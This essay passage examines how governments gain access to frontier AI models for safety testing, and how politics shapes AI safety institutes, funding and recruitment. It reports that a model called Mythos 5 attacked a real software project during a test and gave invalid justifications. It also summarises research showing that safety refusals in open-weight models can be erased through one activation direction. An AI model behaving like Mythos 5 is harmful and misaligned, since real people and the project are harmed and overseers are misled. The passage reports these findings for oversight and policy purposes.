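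The drawback is that the researcher can't always tell which model is answering. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with the same underlying model as its restricted Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 automatically hands certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who tested Fable 5's hacking skills through the public interface would sometimes have been measuring Opus 4.8, and could have badly underestimated the stronger model.

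Open weights let researchers look inside a model and change it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models. In each one, the team found a single pattern in the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, that largely controlled whether the model refused a request. Erasing the pattern made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With only a public interface, the team could have counted refusals but not found their cause or switched it off. The result also means that anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards fairly easily.

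Nobody can withdraw or quietly update a downloaded copy of a model, so another team can repeat the work years later. Singapore's audit of a DeepSeek model also had this advantage.

Internal access covers what a developer keeps from ordinary customers, such as a model's full reasoning or a version without misuse filters. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that by September 2025 Anthropic had given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations unavailable to the public, and data from the classifiers it uses as safeguards.

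The UK AISI relied on this kind of access to investigate why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during the July 2026 test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and examined the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated people, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Filters on the public version would probably have blocked much of the task. Without access to the reasoning, the researchers would have missed the invalid justifications and might have accepted that the model was simply confused.

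Pre-deployment access lets testers study a model before the public can use it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the general public. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later, a newer version succeeded in six of ten, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

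With only public access, the institute could not have run these tests, and the British government would have had to take Anthropic's word for what the model could do. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results don't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. Anthropic also changed its defences in response to earlier government tests, and Ticong points out that testers who arrive after launch are too late to help the developer fix safeguards before anyone uses the model.

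### Who grants access, and can the law compel it?

In most countries, developers decide who gets access to their models. The UK AISI tests models before release on a voluntary basis, as Stan notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Other institutes sign agreements with developers. Anthropic, for example, has promised to share findings with Australia's AI Safety Institute and take part in joint evaluations. It says this mirrors its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, which have included "early access", though it is not clear that all three get models equally early.

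The EU is the main exception. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, either to check compliance when a developer's documents are not enough or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can demand access to the model through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Article 55, to which The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* attributes the power to examine models, instead sets out the duties of developers of the riskiest models.

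These powers belong to the Commission, so a university in Munich or a national institute in Paris can't use them to obtain a model. They could still take part, because the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Act applies to models placed on the EU market, so it may not cover one that a developer reserves for American organisations.

The EU obtained its first restricted Anthropic model by negotiating. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a Commission spokesperson had said in the spring that the Commission would use its August powers to get access to Mythos if necessary. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, around the end of May, and the two sides then spent months negotiating the terms. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that these included how much access Anthropic would have to EU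 systems when European bodies used the model.

ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The Commission has not said whether pressure on Anthropic made a difference. The prospect of enforcement may have helped, but the speed of OpenAI's offer suggests a developer's willingness matters at least as much.

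Regulators also need staff to use their legal powers. The Next Web reports that the EU AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36. If the Commission demanded access to three frontier models at once, it would need many more people who knew how to test them. That is a good reason to recruit evaluators before a dispute begins.

### Which governments could test Mythos?

Britain's institute is the only allied safety institute known to have run and published its own tests of the restricted Mythos models in 2026. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing one in September. Canada and Japan also had access, but its purpose was to protect their computer systems.

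| Government | Who had access | Model | When | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | UK AISI | Mythos Preview | April and May 2026 | Voluntary; the institute published results |
| United Kingdom | UK AISI | Mythos 5 | By July 2026 | Voluntary; cyber tests with misuse filters off |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Mythos Preview | From 2 June 2026 | Finding security weaknesses |
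| Japan | Government and some financial institutions | Mythos Preview | By 5 June 2026 | Cyber defence |
| EU | ENISA | Mythos 5 | By 10 September 2026 | Defensive use only |

Canada and Japan gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations search their software for flaws. On 2 June Anthropic expanded the programme from about 50 organisations to about 200. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reports that Canada has access through its cybersecurity agency, and Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reports that Japan's access is also for cyber defence. Each new partner first had to meet security requirements, according to MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026).

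Information Age lists eleven countries reportedly included in the expansion, among them France, Germany, India and South Korea. Many of the new partners were companies or non-profits that maintain widely used software, so the list doesn't show that eleven governments could evaluate the model. Even a government partner may only have used Mythos to scan its own networks, which would teach it a lot about those networks but perhaps little about whether the model deceives its users. There is no public sign that the Canadian AISI or Japan's institute could study Mythos for deception.

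Less than two weeks after the expansion, the US directive cut off foreign access. Washington lifted the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Mythos 5, however, remained limited to approved American organisations. The UK AISI was an exception and tested Mythos 5 in July.

The exception did not last. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK AISI, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ENISA didn't get it either. OpenAI did let the UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its 3 September release. Later that month, the White House asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AISI until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new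 AI models*, connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. An unnamed US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

By 11 October the US government had reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that developers could again share models with the institute before release. It did not establish whether any tests had resumed. A British evaluator hired in August could therefore have lost access to the newest models within weeks, through no fault of the institute, and then regained permission without knowing how long it would last.

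### What if access ends?

The damage would depend on how far the best restricted models are ahead of those anyone can download. Winter-Levy and two Carnegie Endowment colleagues (2026) call this gap the "frontier premium" in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. They combine a large or small gap with fast or slow progress at the frontier to get four scenarios: "Chokepoint World", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage".

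In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. A few American companies have far more computing power than anyone else and stop competitors from training cheaper models on their outputs. The US government has a reason and the means to restrict the best systems, and it becomes stricter as those systems gain more military uses. Allies may lobby for exceptions, particularly for government agencies.

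A middle power's safety researchers would then find it very hard to do the most urgent evaluations. They could still test open-weight models, but these would be a poor guide to far more advanced systems. University researchers would probably lose access before government ones, so a country with all its recruits in universities would be worse off than one that also had a trusted national institute. Carnegie's general advice is to control something the United States needs, such as part of the chip supply chain, because this helps in almost every scenario. A safety institute alone can't provide that leverage, though Washington may be slower to cut off testers whose findings it uses.

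If the gap between open and closed models is small, losing access to closed models mostly means finding things out later. The UK AISI estimates the gap at roughly four to seven months for cyber tasks. Criminals could exploit a leaked restricted model in that time, but a team with only open weights could still do research that applies to widely used systems. Such a team would depend on companies, many of them Chinese, continuing to publish weights. Downloading the strongest open models as they appear costs little and would keep those models available to the team if publication stopped.

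Neither scenario would end research on how models work internally, on better tests, or on verification. A government unsure of its access could reasonably put its permanent posts in these areas and expand pre-deployment testing when developers cooperate.

### Sharing tools, tests and findings

A new institute doesn't need to write its own testing software. The UK AISI's Inspect is open source, so a team in Nairobi can use the same code as one in London. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that sharing such software would help foreign institutes contribute sooner. Shared software also makes results easier to compare, since differences are less likely to come from how each team set up its test.

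Several institutes have also tested a model together. The US Commerce Department's fact sheet on the November 2024 launch of the international network of institutes describes a first joint exercise, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. Participants tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on general knowledge, on several languages and on whether it invented facts that were missing from a text. The tests weren't very dangerous or difficult, but each institute could run the model without negotiating with a developer because it was open-weight. Joint tests of unreleased models would be much more informative, but also much harder to arrange.

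Thurnherr proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share with the network. They would ask whether the information is sensitive or belongs to a company, and whether a leak could help someone build or misuse a dangerous system.

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Withhold from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons on building an institute | Unfinished research | Access to unreleased models |
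| Testing software and standards | Detailed testing methods | Test results before a model's release |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Test results after a model's release | Companies' secrets and reports of cyber attacks on them |

The scheme's caution is justified because a developer that sees its secrets circulating among a dozen governments can stop sharing them if no law requires cooperation. But this caution means a new institute would get help with everything except early access, which it lacks most. Thurnherr allows for sharing the most sensitive material with individual trusted allies, so Canada, for example, would probably do better to negotiate with the UK than to wait for the network.

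Thurnherr also warns that sharing too much could produce a "monoculture", in which every institute uses the same methods and misses the same problems. A small institute could usefully spend some of its time trying to show that the standard tests are wrong.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) finds that research on verification and shared protocols may be well suited to cooperation between rivals such as the United States and China. Tests of whether a model can help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are riskier, because they involve national security information. Partners can also plant hidden weaknesses in software they build together, although open code is easier to check.

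### Computing power can arrive after the researchers

Canada planned a project to give academic AI researchers, including its CIFAR chairs, priority use of specialised computers. The government allotted C$40m to the organisation running it. ISED, the federal innovation department, found that choosing the three computer systems took a year and three-quarters longer than planned, and preparing the data centres took up to two years longer. Hiring the project's staff was a year late.

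Researchers should have received their shares of computing time in spring 2023, but the allocations came about 18 months late. A postdoc who arrived on schedule with a three-year contract would have spent half of it waiting or using whatever other machines were available. Many organisations had a say in the purchase, equipment was scarce, and once the systems were chosen the parties still had to agree how to divide the time on them. These problems contributed more to the delay than money did. The AI institutes wanted to move faster, while the national bodies wanted the process to be fair to everyone.

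Meanwhile, large language models increased the demand for computing so much that people involved came to see the project as a stopgap, and in 2024 the government announced a C$2bn programme. A government whose safety researchers study large open-weight models should pay for rented computing from the day they start, rather than make them wait for such a project.

### Does headcount still matter when AI does research?

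AI agents can now write code and run experiments, which could help a small team a lot. The hiring managers whom MATS interviewed had already noticed that automation was raising the standard for recruits.

If an institute can measure a problem well, such as a model giving worse safety advice in Korean than in English, a few engineers could use AI agents to try many more solutions than the engineers could test themselves. An institute planning to hire 20 people to run well-defined experiments should probably hire fewer and spend the savings on computing.

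But this depends on having a good measure. Someone first has to notice a failure, define it and build a test that an agent can't pass by cheating. The best agents also come from American companies, so a country that replaced researchers with them would be even more exposed if the US government restricted access again.

Choosing which research is worth doing is a different skill from running experiments. Testing whether a fix works doesn't show whether the problem was worth the effort, so an institute should compare a model's choices with those of experienced researchers before relying on the model to choose problems.

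A small team that skipped this check could waste a lot of work very quickly. Agents make senior researchers with good judgement more valuable, because each can now direct many more experiments. Middle powers already find these researchers the hardest to recruit. Ending junior hiring altogether would be a mistake, since a country that does so will have nobody to promote in ten years.

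## How do politics shape the research agenda?

A government that pays for AI safety research also chooses much of what the research covers. An elected government may reasonably set priorities, such as putting cyber attacks ahead of biased hiring software, because voters can remove ministers who choose badly. It oversteps when it makes researchers change a finding, hides results because they are awkward, or bans every researcher it funds from studying a topic. By this standard, Britain's change to its institute's remit in 2025 was mostly legitimate, but the American government's decision in 2026 to stop its institute from publishing was not. There is no public evidence that either government altered a finding.

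### Britain moves from safety to security

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech.

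Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. Ian Hogarth, its chair, likewise said it had focused on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). That is only partly true, because the institute's remit before the change also included AI's wider effects on society, as The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* points out. When Rishi Sunak set up the institute in 2023, he promised that it would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

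Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI. So the government did not bar the topic, but a grant programme is a poor substitute for an institute that can test unreleased models, and it isn't clear that anyone else in government could have checked those models for bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told The Independent that he could not see whether the government still had a plan for such harms.

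The institute's later work is better evidence than what either side said at the time. It launched the Alignment Project five months after the renaming, then tested frontier models for sabotage and published its experiments on AI persuasion. None of this is narrowly about crime. Kyle had left room for it in his letter, where he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He had also told the institute to test models from any country, open or closed, and its comparison of Chinese open-weight models with closed ones fits that instruction. Researchers who had joined to study discrimination lost their main reason for being there, but the change had little effect on those who had joined to work on alignment.

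American politics may have influenced the timing of the name change. In the same week, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, and Fortune discussed Kyle's announcement alongside Washington's campaign against risk-averse AI policy. There is no public evidence that the United States asked for the new name, and the British government's desire for growth and good relations with Washington was reason enough to adopt it.

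### The United States stops publishing

Four months later, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

The center kept much of its work. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it would still write guidance and test models, and it remained responsible for voluntary agreements with developers. But its evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The statement does not mention the risk of losing control of AI, which Kyle had specifically retained as a concern. The center also gained two jobs that have little to do with safety: assessing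 rival countries' AI, and protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the survival of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, thought the new name marked a turn away from reducing long-term risks and towards innovation, speed and competition. Both were right about the 2025 statement, which kept the testing but changed its purpose. An elected government was entitled to make that change, even if it was a bad idea.

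The events of 2026 are harder to defend. In June the administration told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped, but by November the center, now renamed to include "Super Intelligence", still wasn't publishing. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

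Governments sometimes have to keep test results secret, for example when a report would explain how to get a model to design a pathogen. But the 2025 statement gave the center the job of running *unclassified* evaluations, so national security in general is not enough to explain a complete halt. The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions. It has been just as secretive about how it tests models. In August it finished a voluntary testing framework but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House later refused to give key documents about the framework to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite reaching an agreement with the group in September after a freedom-of-information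 lawsuit.

Nobody has shown that officials changed the center's conclusions, but outsiders have no published report that would let them detect such a change.

Politics also disrupted the center's leadership. Its new director, Collin Burns, lasted less than a week in April 2026. According to Washington Post sources cited in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. The motive is uncertain because this is a second-hand account of anonymous sources. Burns' successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). If the account of Burns' departure is right, it should worry anyone recruiting for a government institute, because these institutes most want experience at a frontier company.

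Some people think closer ties to the White House could bring the center more attention and money, and it needs both. ABC News puts the center's budget at $10m a year, about an eighth of the UK AISI's. The UK AISI has benefited from being close to the prime minister, but it has kept publishing, which makes that closeness much easier to accept.

### The international network drops "safety" too

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes brought together nine countries and the EU in November 2024. Its stated mission was to advance AI safety, help people understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations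 driven forward* attributed the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

| Body | What it dropped or played down | What continued | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI (February 2025) | Bias and freedom of speech | Tests of dangerous abilities; research on loss of control | Criminal misuse team |
| US CAISI (June 2025) | Risks that are hard to demonstrate | Guidance, testing, agreements with developers | Assessing rivals' AI; opposing foreign regulation |
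| International network (December 2025) | The word "safety"; suggesting solutions | The same ten members; shared methods of evaluation | A British coordinator; guidance for outside evaluators |

The new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay, since the American and British members had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The other members seem to have lost little from the change. The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul and the network's first guidance, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to perform at its best. A small institute can use all of this guidance. But measuring a danger does not reduce it, and the network now says much less about what should be done after a bad result.

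The Canadian AISI's paper for the Seoul meeting argued that evaluators should be as open as possible, withholding only details that would help an attacker or spoil a test. The French institute argued that evaluators with few resources should start from the decision their work will inform. The United States is still a member, but its center no longer follows the Canadian advice.

### The Alan Turing Institute

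Kyle put much more direct pressure on the Alan Turing Institute. The institute is a charity but depends on public money, including a five-year, £100m government grant that began in 2024. In July 2025 Kyle wrote to its chair, Doug Gurr, saying that defence and national security should be at the core of its work and that its leadership should reflect the change. He warned that the government might review the grant.

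The institute was already in trouble. More than 90 of its staff had signed a letter of no confidence in its leaders in December 2024, and a restructuring had put about 50 jobs, roughly a tenth of the total, at risk. In August 2025 a group of staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates British charities, and warned that the institute could collapse if it lost its funding. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her departure in September. The institute promised more work on defence but kept programmes in health and the environment.

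It is difficult to say how much of this Kyle caused. Many staff had lost confidence in Innes and the job cuts had begun before Kyle wrote his letter. But the letter did narrow the institute's choices, because its trustees could hardly ignore the source of most of its money.

A minister can decide to spend more public money on defence research. If Kyle had announced a new defence grant and let the Turing Institute compete for it, few people could have objected. But he linked an existing grant to the choice of the Institute's leaders, which the trustees of a British charity are supposed to make themselves. This was less serious than the American publication ban, because Kyle isn't known to have asked anyone to change or withhold a finding. It was still more intrusive than his treatment of the UK AISI, a government body whose remit he could properly change.

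The Turing Institute continued its work on AI safety after the dispute. Its data-poisoning study with the UK AISI and Anthropic came out in October 2025, three months after the letter. That work is about security, which is what the minister wanted. Someone studying AI's effects on inequality might have found it harder to get support.

### South Korea tests the models it promotes

South Korea's science ministry runs the competition to build national AI models and oversees the state research institute that houses the models' testers. If a model did badly on safety, the ministry would have to choose between embarrassing its own programme and playing down the result, and the testers would know this before they wrote their report.

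No public evidence shows that the ministry has interfered with a test. It has also been willing to disappoint a powerful company, though in a case where doing so served its own policy. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, from the competition because its model relied on a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. The competition was meant to reduce dependence on foreign AI. The ministry's handling of an entirely Korean model that performed very well but was unsafe would show more about whether it would let politics affect a test.

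The American center is in a similar position, since it evaluates American models and also defends American technology against foreign rules. Any middle power that paid for a national model and then evaluated it would face the same kind of conflict. A government could still do both if it made the evaluations open to checking. South Korea, for example, could publish each model's safety results in full, including failures, and ask Japan's institute to repeat a sample of the tests. The two institutes already hold joint workshops, so this would take little extra work. It would also show foreign recruits that their results would be published.

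### Suspicion of Chinese talent programmes

Politics can affect who does the research as well as what they study. The US Department of Justice began its China Initiative in 2018 to combat economic espionage. It came to include prosecutions of academics accused of not telling American funding agencies about their links to Chinese universities or talent programmes.

Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, was the best-known defendant in the US Justice Department's China Initiative. A jury convicted him in 2021 of lying about his part in the Thousand Talents Plan and of tax offences. Other cases collapsed, including the one against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Prosecutors charged him in January 2021 and dropped the charges a year later. The department ended the initiative in February 2022, acknowledging that the programme had created a perception of bias against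 people with ties to China.

A funding agency is entitled to know whether a professor has a second employer. Lieber was convicted of lying, and taking part in a Chinese programme was not itself a crime. But the failed prosecutions under the China Initiative gave innocent scientists reason to fear ordinary collaboration, and that fear can keep researchers away from a topic even when no government forbids it. The initiative may also have helped China by making its offers more attractive to scientists who felt unwelcome in America. Lieber took a post in Shenzhen in 2025.

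American law became more specific with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which bars people on federally funded research projects from "malign" foreign talent programmes, mainly those linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A British or Canadian scheme would not normally count. Even so, a middle power that offers joint posts to researchers in the United States should put every payment and duty in a written contract that the American employer has seen, because Lieber got into trouble for hiding such an arrangement.

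Middle powers also have to decide how to treat their own applicants. Judging by the Carnegie Endowment's sample of top AI researchers, a country that rejected everyone with a first degree from China would lose over half of its potential recruits. Canada has a narrower rule. Since 2024 it has refused federal grants in sensitive fields, including AI, to researchers affiliated with listed foreign institutions. The rule applies regardless of where researchers come from, and they can comply by giving up the affiliation.

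### Canada's dispute over diversity rules

The Canada Research Chairs are the country's main professorships for attracting and keeping researchers, with up to 2,285 posts. In 2003, eight women academics filed a human rights complaint arguing that the programme under-represented women and other groups. A 2006 settlement required universities to monitor who got the chairs and to recruit more widely. After another complaint, the government introduced firmer targets from 2017, and since 2021 universities that miss them have risked losing chairs.

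Some universities have met their targets by restricting who can apply. In April 2026 Memorial University in Newfoundland advertised five posts open only to groups such as women, Indigenous people, racialized people and people with disabilities. The advertisement caused a national row.

The Macdonald-Laurier Institute (2026), a right-leaning think tank, argues that such rules have made Canadian research worse. Its evidence is a comparison of chairholders by h-index. A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers that others have cited at least 20 times each. White and Asian men with chairs average 38, women 28, and Black and Indigenous chairholders 18. Much of this variation reflects differences in career length, seniority and field. After adjusting for these, the gap between women and men at the time of appointment is about three points.

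One result in the same report undermines its main claim. If the targets had led universities to appoint weaker researchers, the gaps at appointment should have widened after 2017, but they did not. The report explains this by saying that universities were already favouring these groups before the formal targets. That may be true, given the 2006 settlement, but then the figures can't show what effect the targets had.

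Its cost estimate is weaker still. The think tank divides a chair's annual value by the holder's h-index to get a price of about C$5,000 a point, and concludes that changes since 2015 in who holds the chairs cost C$18m a year. This divides a yearly payment by a lifetime total, since a chair pays C$200,000 every year but an h-index of 37 builds up over a career. The h-index also doesn't measure how well someone trains students, which matters a great deal in a field short of supervisors.

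The programme's own evaluation, SSHRC's *Evaluation of the Canada Research Chairs Program (CRCP)* (2023), reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the targets had helped to attract and keep a diverse group of excellent researchers, partly by removing barriers. Its strongest figures concern the chairs in general and are encouraging. Chairholders went from publishing 4.9 papers a year before the award to 7.7 during it, while similar researchers without chairs went from 4.6 to 5.7. The citation impact of chairholders' work fell slightly more than the comparison group's but stayed well above the world average.

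These figures don't settle the dispute either, because they cover chairs funded between 2009 and 2018, mostly before the targets could have had much effect. An evaluation that a federal agency commissions of its own programme may also be too favourable. A convincing study would compare similar universities under stronger and weaker pressure to meet their targets, and assess the quality of the candidates they rejected as well as those they appointed.

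Restricted competitions are the bigger worry for AI safety. If only five people in the world are able and willing to lead a new alignment group in Halifax, a rule that excludes three of them could leave the post empty. A university can avoid this by meeting its target across all its chairs and keeping posts in the scarcest specialisms open to everyone. The targets might also steer chairs away from AI. The Macdonald-Laurier Institute found that male chairholders in science and engineering were about twice as likely as female ones to work in AI, so a university that needs more women to meet its target could find it easier to advertise a post in biology than one in AI.

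The think tank wants the government to end the targets, which is a legitimate request. It also wants the government to terminate grants for what it calls scholar-activism, which would be much more dangerous. Officials would have to identify such research by its political vocabulary, and work on bias in AI would be an obvious candidate for cancellation. Requiring applicants to use the vocabulary of diversity has a similar fault, because it rewards researchers for describing their work in terms that officials like.

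Neither side says much about money, which may matter more for recruiting from abroad. SSHRC reports that inflation has cut the value of a chair by about 53% since 2000, and that universities use a shrinking share of chairs to attract new researchers.

### Companies and philanthropists

On the day it renamed the UK AISI, the British government announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. In the press release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he hoped the company's Claude model could help government agencies. The government was therefore both testing Anthropic's models for danger and considering using them in its own offices.

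Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw a risk in the UK AISI's closer ties to defence. Khlaaf (2025) warned that superficial checks could give unsafe systems official approval, and said that evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". Full insulation is impossible while developers can refuse testers access. The UK AISI has shown that it can embarrass a partner, since it reported misconduct by Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July 2026. Subtler influence would be harder to detect. An institute that needs Anthropic's next model might, without being asked, choose a research question that interests the company over one that irritates it.

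Developers sometimes want strong testers. OpenAI, for example, has urged American policymakers to give US CAISI more money and support. The company may be acting out of public spirit, but a respected federal tester could also help it fend off stricter state laws or reassure its customers.

Philanthropists also influence which problems researchers study. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long been the largest charitable funder of AI safety, so its view of which problems matter has shaped many researchers' careers. Funders can also have ties to the companies their grantees study. In 2017, Coefficient Giving gave OpenAI $30m and received a seat on its board. The Astralis Foundation's call for research on middle powers is based on the foundation's forecast that AI will soon automate AI research, so researchers who think this unlikely have less reason to apply.

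Donors have as much right as governments to choose research topics, but voters can't remove them. This matters less when there are many donors. Relying on donors also leaves researchers exposed if one fails. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable Future Fund collapsed too, and AI safety groups lost money they had been counting on. A government grant would have been safer at that time, but government funding may have seemed less safe to staff at the Turing Institute in 2025.

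### Which safeguards have held?

| Safeguard | Example | Tested under pressure? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal independence | Alan Turing Institute | Yes | Programme and leadership changed anyway |
| Multi-year budget | The Turing Institute's five-year grant | Yes | The minister could still threaten a review |
| Outside peer review | Canada Research Chairs | Partly | Reviewers still judge quality, but targets affect whom they see |
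| Freedom to publish | UK AISI and US CAISI | Yes, in the United States | US CAISI stopped publishing |
| Funding from several countries | Alignment Project, LawZero | No | – |

Legal independence does little to protect a body with one main funder. The Turing Institute had trustees and a charter, but it could not replace the government's money. The UK AISI has fewer formal protections. In November 2024 Kyle said he wanted to make it an arm's-length body, which would have put some distance between it and ministers, but in July 2026 it moved into the prime minister's department. So far it has been protected because successive governments have valued its work.

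The Turing grant lasted long enough for the institute to plan its work, but it wasn't secure enough for the institute to refuse a minister. A multi-year budget would protect an institute better if ministers could cut it only for reasons agreed in advance, such as fraud or a failed independent review.

Outside peer review protects the quality of individual appointments better than it protects the research agenda. At least three reviewers assess each nominee for a Canada Research Chair, which makes it hard for a minister to appoint a friend. But reviewers can't consider people the university didn't nominate or subjects it didn't advertise for.

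Freedom to publish is the most valuable of these safeguards because it exposes failures in the others, but it is weak where it rests on habit. The UK AISI published a damaging account of its own July 2026 test, which is a good sign, though no minister is known to have tried to stop it. A government could strengthen this freedom by letting its institute publish any finding after, say, 90 days unless a minister explains the reason for delay to a parliamentary committee, which could hear dangerous details in private. Ministers should also give instructions in writing. Critics could argue with Kyle about bias because he had set out the change in a public letter, whereas an informal request to report to the White House leaves them little to argue with.

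Funding from several countries looks promising because no single government could then shut down a project. But Canada and Germany are each providing about half of LawZero's new public money, and losing either would hurt it badly. Most backers of these projects are also American allies, so Washington could pressure several of them at once. A fund with five or six contributors, none providing more than a quarter of the money, would be harder to pressure.
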